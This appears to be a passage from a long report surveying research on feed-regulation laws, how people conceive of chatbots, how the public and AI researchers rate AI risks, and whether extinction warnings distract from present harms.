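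Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, arguing that their feeds convey to users the message "we think you will find this interesting". Judge Edward Davila was not persuaded. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) called the choice of posts "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests, which the companies' software predicts without understanding the posts. The companies replied that their employees make expressive choices, such as deciding that the algorithm should maximise engagement, which is close to what supporters of the law say about them.

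The legislators who wrote the law describe the feed as something that hooks users, yet the law's feed rules have survived so far partly because a judge saw the feed as a reflection of users' interests. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a feed that closely reflects someone's interests may be hard to stop using. The ruling was preliminary, and the companies appealed. Later in August, Davila also refused to suspend the rules during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The state was still defending the rules in October, when Bonta told the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

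The European Union had already given adults as well as children a way to avoid personalised feeds. Since August 2023 its Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Users have to choose this version, because the personalised feed can remain the default. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from switching users back to the personalised feed after they had chosen the other one. The belief that feeds hook people has also influenced European regulators. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the same act.

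### Testing a chronological feed

Large experiments have tested roughly the remedy these laws prescribe. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and a team of academics and Meta employees randomly assigned consenting adults to either a chronological feed or the usual algorithmic one for three months. The study, published in *Science* in 2023, included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

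People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram. This supports part of the belief behind the laws, that personalised ranking keeps people on the platforms longer. It doesn't show that people were addicted, since they also spend longer on things they enjoy. They spent some of the time saved on other apps, which for Instagram users included TikTok and YouTube. A law that covers every large platform might leave fewer alternatives.

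The chronological feed also showed people on both platforms more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while showing Facebook users less abusive language. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or the other main political attitudes they measured.

Three months is a short time to change political views, especially during a bitter election. The participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, and publishers still wrote posts to suit the algorithm, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if a whole country switched. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison was with an unusually cautious version of the feed.

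Researchers cannot learn how a feed algorithm first affected people by taking it away after years of use. In a 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Germain Gauthier and colleagues switched some users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others the opposite way. Switching to the algorithm made users' views on some political issues more conservative, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off.

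The laws in California and New York are about children's sleep, anxiety and compulsive use. For these laws, the most important omission in the election experiments is that Guess and colleagues studied adults and focused on politics. They did not test whether a chronological feed improves any of these problems.

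## What people think a chatbot is

Folk theories about social media feeds are mostly guesses about which posts an algorithm will pick. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write fluently and call themselves "I", so people can disagree about the more basic question of what kind of thing they are talking to. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), software that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to give useful answers. Some people think of a chatbot as a kind of calculator, and others as something closer to a person. The evidence that people hold these different mental models is much stronger than the evidence that the two groups want different laws.

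### What "AI" brings to mind

For *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They gave each person one of four terms at random (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten technologies used it. The answers varied with the term for every technology except social robots, which people picked about equally often under all four terms.

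Most respondents thought that virtual assistants and driverless cars used AI, but most did not think that Google Search or Netflix recommendations did, though both relied on it. So people who told a pollster in 2018 that AI worried them were often not thinking of the AI they used every day.

A second experiment in the same survey suggests that the label has little effect on whether people want oversight. Respondents were asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. About 82 percent of Americans agreed, and the appendix published by the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford research group behind the survey, reports no detectable difference between the three wordings. But almost anyone can agree that a technology needs careful management, whatever they imagine it to be. People were less supportive when the survey described a more powerful technology. Their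 support for developing machines that could do almost any job better than a typical person was about a quarter of a point lower, on a five-point scale, than their support for developing AI.

That was four years before ChatGPT. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an October 2025 survey by the polling company Second Raven, asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

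Overall, 50 percent agreed that the benefits were greater and 20 percent disagreed. Among people who had considered only how AI affected individuals like themselves, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. But the interview came after the question, so some people may have been justifying an opinion they already held. Someone who dislikes AI will probably mention lost jobs when asked why. The question was about benefits rather than regulation, so the poll can't show whether people who think about society want stricter rules.

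### Metaphors for AI

Many people find it hard to describe their mental model of AI directly. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked for a metaphor instead. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month, for 12 months in all, and had them complete the sentence "AI is like". The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers had 11,790 usable metaphors after discarding 276 that read as if ChatGPT had written them.

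Software grouped similar metaphors into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. The most common metaphors were a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent), a robot (8 percent) and a computer (7 percent). Only 2 percent of people compared AI to a friend and 1 percent to a god. Fifty-seven people, or 0.5 percent, called it a thief, often because it copies other people's work.

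To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers had a language model estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI":

score = log [P(he or she) ÷ P(it)]

People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The share of metaphors scoring above zero rose by 34 percent over the period. "AI is a teacher", for example, scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". Warmth, which covers friendliness and good intentions, rose by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent.

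The software scored warmth by checking whether a metaphor was closer in meaning to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones. It made some odd mistakes, such as giving a warm score to "Shoddy thief" and a cold score to a comparison with a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave. Over thousands of answers, many of these errors should cancel out, so the trend is more believable than any single score. Because different people answered each month, the study can't show that any individual changed their mind.

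The metaphors also predicted how much people trusted AI. Demographics and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 percent. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm or competent trusted it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, so seeing AI as human-like does not always mean trusting it. These findings are correlational, and people who already enjoy using AI may choose friendlier metaphors. Cheng and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use AI, but not support for regulation.

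*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) collected metaphors again and examined what people then asked a chatbot. People whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55 percent higher odds of asking it at least one subjective personal question. A person's choice of metaphor therefore seems to indicate how they will use a chatbot, as well as how they feel about it.

### Agency and experience

Mind attribution means crediting a system with thoughts, feelings or intentions. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot and God. Participants judged, for example, which of two characters was more able to feel pain or make plans.

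Factor analysis, the method behind the psychometric map of hazards, reduced these judgments to two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pleasure, and agency is the capacity to plan, exercise self-control and act. People credited the baby with a lot of experience and little agency, and God with the reverse. They thought the robot had some agency but almost no experience. They tended to think characters with more agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong, and were more reluctant to hurt characters with more experience. By that logic, people who see agency in an AI might blame or fear it, while people who see experience might want to protect it.

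Presenting chatbots as companions can lead people to attribute more mental capacities to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI watched either a short video that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then rated how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups.

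Participants rated chatbots' cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 4.60 on average, compared with 1.75 for emotional ones. Even the companion video raised the emotional rating only to 2.15, so it did not persuade many people that chatbots have feelings. Trust in chatbots was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) similarly found in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that people who thought an LLM was intelligent were more likely to take its advice, but people who thought it had feelings were not.

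In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67 percent gave it at least some capacity. This figure is often quoted, but it doesn't show that most people think ChatGPT is conscious. It includes everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on a 100-point scale, from people who thought consciousness barely possible to people who were sure of it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review of this research, points out that people who were more familiar with AI credited it with more consciousness, which counts against the expectation that the belief will fade as people get used to chatbots.

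A chatbot's style also affects how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot seemed more conscious when its replies contained emotion or reflection on its own thinking, while knowledge had less effect. The same feature could make a chatbot seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another.

The 2023 study measured beliefs about ChatGPT's mind, not opinions about laws, though a University of Waterloo press release about the study calls such public attitudes "a key consideration in designing and regulating AI".

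### AI with subjective experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey that did ask about laws. In May 2024, 825 American adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 AI researchers answered the same questions. The researchers had all published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal in 2022. Only 6.2 percent of the researchers who received the invitation took part, but the invitation did not reveal the topic, so an interest in machine consciousness is unlikely to explain who replied.

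The survey defined subjective experience for participants as perceiving and feeling things, such as sounds, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The public's median estimate of the probability that some AI system already had it was 5 percent, and the researchers' was 1 percent. These estimates are much more sceptical than the 67 percent figure. The public's medians were 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100, and the researchers' were 25 and 70 percent.

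The two groups' forecasts were fairly similar, but they differed more over rules for AI systems with subjective experience:

| Statement | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban them | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate them immediately | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
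| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed |

Members of the public were more cautious than the researchers, but far more of them wanted immediate regulation than a ban. Dreksler and colleagues note that an earlier survey, which asked about "sentient" AI, found majority support for a ban. Support for banning something this unfamiliar may depend heavily on how the question is worded.

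These answers do not show that people want regulation *because* an AI might have feelings. The researchers did not ask the same questions about AI without subjective experience, and many of the 66 percent might have wanted immediate regulation of any advanced AI. Their motives are also unclear, since someone could support safeguards to protect people from the AI or to protect the AI from people. The second motive was probably less common, because both groups were divided on whether to protect such an AI's welfare for its own sake, while large majorities thought it should be accountable for its actions. Each person saw only seven of the 14 statements about governance and risk, so each percentage comes from about half the sample.

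Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the listed tasks. People who hold the public's view and then see a chatbot do a therapist's job well could decide either that it has feelings or that therapy doesn't require them.

### Tool, agent or companion

People commonly see a chatbot as a tool, an agent or a companion, and each picture seems to lead to a different kind of rule. When a tool injures someone, people usually blame a defect or a careless user, so those who see a chatbot as a tool might favour product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Those who see an agent with goals of its own might want strict controls or a ban, because compensation may seem too late once it has done something terrible. The worry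 about a companion is that it will manipulate a lonely or young person, or that the person will become too attached to it, which suggests child protection measures such as age limits and parental consent.

Research on other subjects suggests that metaphors can affect policy preferences. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read a description of crime as a virus were more likely to favour rehabilitation than people who read a description of it as a beast. Later attempts to replicate this result have had mixed success.

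*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* is the most direct test of whether seeing AI as an agent affects support for banning it. Its four experiments, with 2,702 Americans, described an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the other version, it stayed off until someone switched it on. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and whether they supported banning some advanced kinds of AI.

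Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that tested this, but didn't detectably change their support for bans in any of them. Describing Corion as sentient (able to feel) increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in the largest.

This is evidence against a strong link between seeing AI as an agent and wanting a ban, but a weak link could still exist. People who thought AI more harmful tended to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But Corion's autonomy raised perceived harm only slightly. If perceived harm does increase support for bans, such a small rise would affect support even less, and even the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, would probably have missed the effect. The questions were also about bans on other things, such as AI-enhanced humans, not assistants like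 Corion.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the link between tools and liability. Americans in the study read seven or eight pages about either LLMs or recommendation systems. Some read a version with human-like language, such as a statement that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read a version that referred only to the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a customer finding a restaurant closed because its chatbot had given the wrong hours.

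Across the two technologies combined, the human-like language had little or no effect on whom people blamed, how much they feared losing control of AI, or almost all the other opinions that Hou and colleagues measured. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but they placed about as much responsibility on users and developers as before.

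So a writer's choice of words seems to matter less than the content. There could still be a link between seeing a chatbot as a tool and wanting its maker to pay for harm. Most participants had probably formed their own idea of AI long before the experiment, and a few edited pages may not have changed it. To test the link, researchers would need to change that idea, or at least measure it, and then ask who should pay.

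The link between companions and child protection is plausible but rests on weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues' video made chatbots seem more human-like, but they did not ask viewers about rules for children. Lawmakers have connected the two. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

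One case can involve more than one of these pictures. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the company behind Character.AI, an app whose companion chatbots her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The mother blamed the harm on a companion, which fits the companion picture. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product, so she could use product liability law, which the tool picture suggests.

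## How the public and AI researchers rate the risks of AI

Since psychologists compared 30 hazards in the 1970s, other researchers have added AI to similar surveys, and several teams have put the same questions to both the public and people who study or build AI. The public expects much less benefit from AI than the experts do and sees more risk in it. But both groups worry about many of the same harms, and in the United States most people in each group fear too little regulation more than too much.

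### AI among other hazards

The Basel Risk Norms, the largest set of psychometric ratings so far, cover 1,004 hazards, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) built the norms by having 1,506 people each rate the riskiness of 100 hazards from −100 to 100. Another 2,360 people each rated 20 hazards on nine qualities like those in the 1978 study, such as dread and newness.

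The researchers then looked for a few underlying scores that could summarise the nine qualities. The first score combined dread, fatality and similar qualities, and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Newness and unfamiliarity were related at least as closely to this score as to the second, so the second did not represent unknown risk as expected. It also explained barely more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Dread risk and unknown risk may therefore be less distinct than the early maps of a few dozen hazards suggested. That makes it harder to tell whether people fear AI because it is dreadful or because it is new.

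Hussain and colleagues analyse the hazards as a group and give no separate scores for AI, nuclear energy or vaccination. They finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Before ChatGPT, Americans seem to have worried little about AI. In a ranking of 100 public risks from the 2010s by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, AI came 90th for worry and 88th for priority, while air pollution came 16th and 6th. AI came 97th for disaster potential, whereas nuclear power was near the top in the early surveys.

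Concern rose soon after ChatGPT appeared. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021, 37 percent said they were more concerned, as did 38 percent in December 2022. The share was 52 percent by August 2023 and still 50 percent in 2025. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the news about it had some effect, but the question can't show which features of AI people had come to fear.

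### Rating 71 possible futures

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. The journal *AI & Society* later published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

Each participant read 15 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs", drawn at random from a list of 71. Participants judged how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. They answered on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to a range from −100 to +100.

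On average, the public rated risk at 34.7 and the academics rated it at 19.3. For benefit, the averages were −5.2 for the public and 15.3 for the academics. Neighbouring answers on the six-point scale are 40 points apart, so the groups differed by less than half a step on risk and about half a step on benefit. Both groups' average ratings for overall value were negative, at −19.7 for the public and −4.0 for the academics. These averages depend heavily on which futures were listed. A list with more disasters would have made both groups look gloomier, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either group's score.

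Brauner and colleagues also used regression, which finds the equation that best predicts one rating from others. With every rating divided by 100, the equations were

public: value ≈ −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

academics: value ≈ −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, that person will tend to rate AI's overall value about 3.6 points lower (a weight of −0.361). Among academics, the same difference in risk goes with a value rating only about 2 points lower. Benefit has about twice the weight of risk for the public and about three times the weight for academics.

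It would be easy to conclude that academics have a better opinion of AI because they give its risks less weight. But putting the public's average risk and benefit into the academics' equation gives

−0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) ≈ −0.20

which is almost exactly the value the public gave. The academics' average is higher because they saw less risk and more benefit in the first place. The difference in weights also nearly disappears when the researchers compare the 71 futures instead of the people who rated them. The weight of risk is then −0.504 for the public and −0.483 for the academics.

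*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the public's half of these results. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96 percent of the variation in value across the futures, and likelihood had no significant effect. This close fit is unsurprising, because someone who finds a future both safe and useful will nearly always call it good. It doesn't show that making AI seem safer would make people like it more. Among the public, risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64, as one would expect if many people judge both by their overall feeling about AI. Among the academics, the correlation was only −0.30.

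### Where the public and the academics differ most

The table shows nine futures on which the two groups were far apart in likelihood, risk or both.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, academics | Risk, public | Risk, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| escapes human control | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| makes people lonely | 25.9 | −21.6 | 39.8 | 17.6 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
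| improves our relationships | −46.3 | 0.0 | 32.5 | −31.4 |
| explains its decisions | −0.1 | 30.2 | 11.3 | −50.8 |
| creates many jobs | −30.5 | 16.0 | 29.0 | −21.3 |
| flies aeroplanes by itself | 25.2 | 44.9 | 37.0 | −13.0 |
| favours certain groups of people | 13.0 | 66.7 | 38.2 | 62.3 |
| writes news by itself | 55.5 | 81.0 | 50.3 | 70.2 |

The public and the academics differed widely on how likely loss of control and loneliness are. The public leaned towards expecting both, while the academics leaned towards expecting neither. The two groups differed less on how risky these futures would be, especially loss of control.

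Most of the widest gaps between the German public's and the academics' risk ratings are about futures that sound pleasant. The public thought it somewhat risky for AI to improve people's relationships or create jobs, and the academics did not. Perhaps many participants were rating AI in general rather than the specific statement, or didn't believe the benefit would happen. The academics saw more risk than the public in some other futures, including AI that favours certain groups, writes news or watches people in public.

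The risk ratings also seem to mix how bad something would be with how likely it is. The academics rated the destruction of humanity as less than half as risky as AI writing the news. They can't have thought it was the smaller harm, so they presumably rated it low because they didn't expect it to happen.

Each person rated only 15 of the 71 futures, so about 25 academics and 230 members of the public rated each one. A gap of a few points on a single future therefore means little. The overall pattern is more reliable. The two groups' ratings of overall value had a correlation of 0.86 across all 71 futures, so they mostly agreed on which futures were better.

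### Agreement on harms in America and Britain

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025). The experts were people living in the United States who had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences and who confirmed that their work related to AI.

| View | US public | AI experts |
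|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
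| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public and the experts differ widely on benefits and jobs, but not on false information and bias. A third of the public weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them personally, so some of the gap on benefits comes from people who had no firm view. The public was more pessimistic about jobs overall, but only 33 percent expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 62 percent of the experts.

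*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London, found much the same. It compared 4,260 survey replies from AI researchers in 92 countries, collected in the summer of 2024, with surveys of the British public from 2023. Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits at least equalled its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. When asked to pick harms from a list, however, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The comparison is rough because only the public surveys were limited to Britain, though the British researchers answered much like the others.

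O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. They sorted the answers into about 50 categories, and the largest, malicious use, had only 10.6 percent. They emphasise that only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. But they put related worries in separate categories, including alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12 percent, more than any single category. Because researchers gave only their biggest worry, we also can't tell how many had extinction as their second or third.

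### Agreement on regulation

The public and the experts in Pew's surveys had very different expectations of AI but gave similar answers about regulation. About 60 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of both groups also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, or that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

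The public and experts can perceive AI very differently and still want similar levels of regulation. Many experts may want rules because they think AI is both very useful and very dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public.

How far the public and AI researchers agree also depends on the question. Pew asked whether people worried more that government would regulate AI too little or too much, and a person can worry about weak regulation without supporting any particular rule. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI with subjective experience, the public favored immediate regulation much more than the researchers did.

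### Which features of AI worry people

Most of these surveys measure how many people have a worry, not whether that worry makes them more concerned about AI overall. The evidence for such an effect is strongest for loss of human control, because researchers have tested it experimentally. Describing the imaginary assistant Corion as autonomous made people see AI as slightly more harmful every time researchers tested this.

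The German public thought it very risky for AI to administer justice (64.6), make political decisions (62.8), decide whom to hire and fire (58.0) or escape human control (57.2). In Pew's 2024 survey, 55 percent of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In a December 2022 Pew survey, 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. These answers cover more than one fear. A patient who wants a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis may never have thought about AI escaping human control.

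Surveys find concern about deception more consistently than concern about any other risk. False information worried more Americans than job loss or bias, and disinformation was among the top three harms in Britain. The German public gave its highest risk rating (68.4) to criminals misusing AI, which would include fraud. Experts share these worries. Deception ranks below loss of control here only because none of these studies tested whether it raises concern about AI in general.

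Most Americans worry about job loss, and Germans thought it likely and fairly risky. The evidence is a little weaker than for deception because job loss was not in the British public's top three. The results for loss of human contact are less consistent. As many Americans worry about it as about job loss, but the German public rated the risk of loneliness at 39.8, only slightly above its average for all 71 futures, and the British public put customer service ahead of social interaction.

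The evidence on unequal benefit is the weakest. A large majority of the researchers in the London survey worried that some people would gain more from AI than others, but O’Donovan and colleagues have no matching figure for the public. The German public thought it fairly risky for an elite to influence AI (45.1), but that is only indirectly about who benefits. Unequal benefit could still matter a great deal, because only a quarter of Americans expect to benefit from AI personally, and the history of GM food suggests that people who expect no benefit have little reason to accept any risk.

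### Who counts as an expert

These comparisons all depend on whom the researchers counted as experts. Of the 119 academics in the German study, only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities. Another 51 said they were well informed, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. Half of the academics had five years' experience or less. Brauner and colleagues recruited them partly through their own networks and asked people to pass the invitation on.

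The London team invited a much wider group, researchers who had written AI papers posted on a popular preprint server. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3 percent of the 99,516 invited. Nobody knows whether the other researchers were more or less worried than those 4,260. McClain and colleagues likewise warn that their results represent only the experts who replied.

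Most of the experts in Pew's survey were men, and the men were more optimistic about AI. Among male experts, 63 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of female experts. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, still far above the public's 17 percent.

Experts' financial interests may also affect how they rate the risks. Sixty percent of Pew's university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those who worked in companies. In the London survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. These results resemble Sjöberg's finding that experts see the risks they are responsible for as especially small. They don't prove that being paid by a company changes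 anyone's judgment, since people who trust AI companies are more likely to take jobs in them.

Other groups of experts sound much more alarmed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 specialists how severe AI risks are, using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The panel concluded that many of the risks could be catastrophic. People who agree to spend that much time on AI risks probably take them more seriously than the average conference author.

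Some employees of AI companies are alarmed too. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction, and asked companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. The signatories had worked at companies that build the most advanced models, and their fear is hard to explain by self-interest, though 13 signatures can't show what share of staff feel the same way. The London survey probably includes few people like them, because 77 percent of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

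AI researchers are experts on how AI systems work, but that gives them no special knowledge of loneliness or the job market. Psychologists and economists may be better guides to those subjects.

### Mistakes and differences in values

Friedman writes that people who campaign to raise awareness of AI and other dangers assume voters would give these dangers more priority if they understood the potential damage. That treats low concern as a mistake. People who think the public worries too much about AI often assume the reverse, that the public would worry less if it understood the risks better.

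The public can only be mistaken about questions that have an answer. In the 2023 survey that the London team used, 36 percent of the British public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Taken literally, that was wrong, because radiologists in a large Swedish trial had already used AI to help find breast cancers. (Some people probably meant that the harm would outweigh the good.)

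The public's forecasts may sometimes be more accurate than the academics'. The German public thought AI was fairly likely to write scientific articles by itself within ten years (44.0), while the academics thought it less likely (18.5). In 2025 a paper written by software from the company Sakana AI passed peer review for a workshop at a leading AI conference. Most of the other forecasts run into the 2030s, so it is too early to say who was right about those.

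People can also give different answers because AI would affect them differently. The German public saw some personal risk in AI threatening their careers (15.1), while the academics saw little (−13.3), and both groups could be right about their own prospects.

Differences in values are easiest to see where the two groups agree about the risk. The public and the academics thought it about equally risky for AI to decide whom to hire and fire (58.0 and 56.3), but the public rated the idea's overall value much lower (−45.5 compared with −21.8). Both groups also thought AI would probably destroy many jobs and that this was risky, but the public rated it as clearly bad (−33.5) and the academics as roughly neutral (2.9). Teaching the public how AI works would not settle whether losing those jobs is acceptable.

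Even this difference may partly reflect the two groups' expectations as well as their values. The academics, unlike the public, also thought AI was more likely than not to create many jobs. So they may have imagined workers losing one job and finding another, while the public imagined them staying unemployed. To separate values from expectations, researchers would have to tell both groups exactly what happens to the workers and then ask whether the result is good.

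## Warnings of human extinction

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In experiments, warnings like this raise concern only a little, and people seem readier to act on threats to jobs and children. Yet extinction would fall at the far end of dread risk in the psychometric studies, since few harms could be more catastrophic, involuntary or uncontrollable. If dread is what makes people want regulation, warnings of extinction should move the public more than any other warning about AI.

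### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics think warnings of extinction are themselves harmful. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made a milder argument for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken the governance of AI.

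Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data.

Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so the groups' texts were similar in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading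 about existential threats changed the average ratings.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested so many hypotheses that a few results would look significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter test that allows for this. Only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 passed it. The June increase did not pass when measured on a ten-point version of the catastrophe question.

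If the headlines had distracted people, their concern about present harms should have fallen, but in February it rose slightly. The best evidence for distraction is a 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly failed the stricter test. However, the June experiment used the same question with more people and found no drop. A small effect is still possible, though a large one looks unlikely.

People in every group in June also thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, including those who had just read about one. Yet they rated the impact of both about the same, which is hard to take literally. Like the German public and academics, they may have let their doubts about whether something would happen affect their ratings of how bad it would be.

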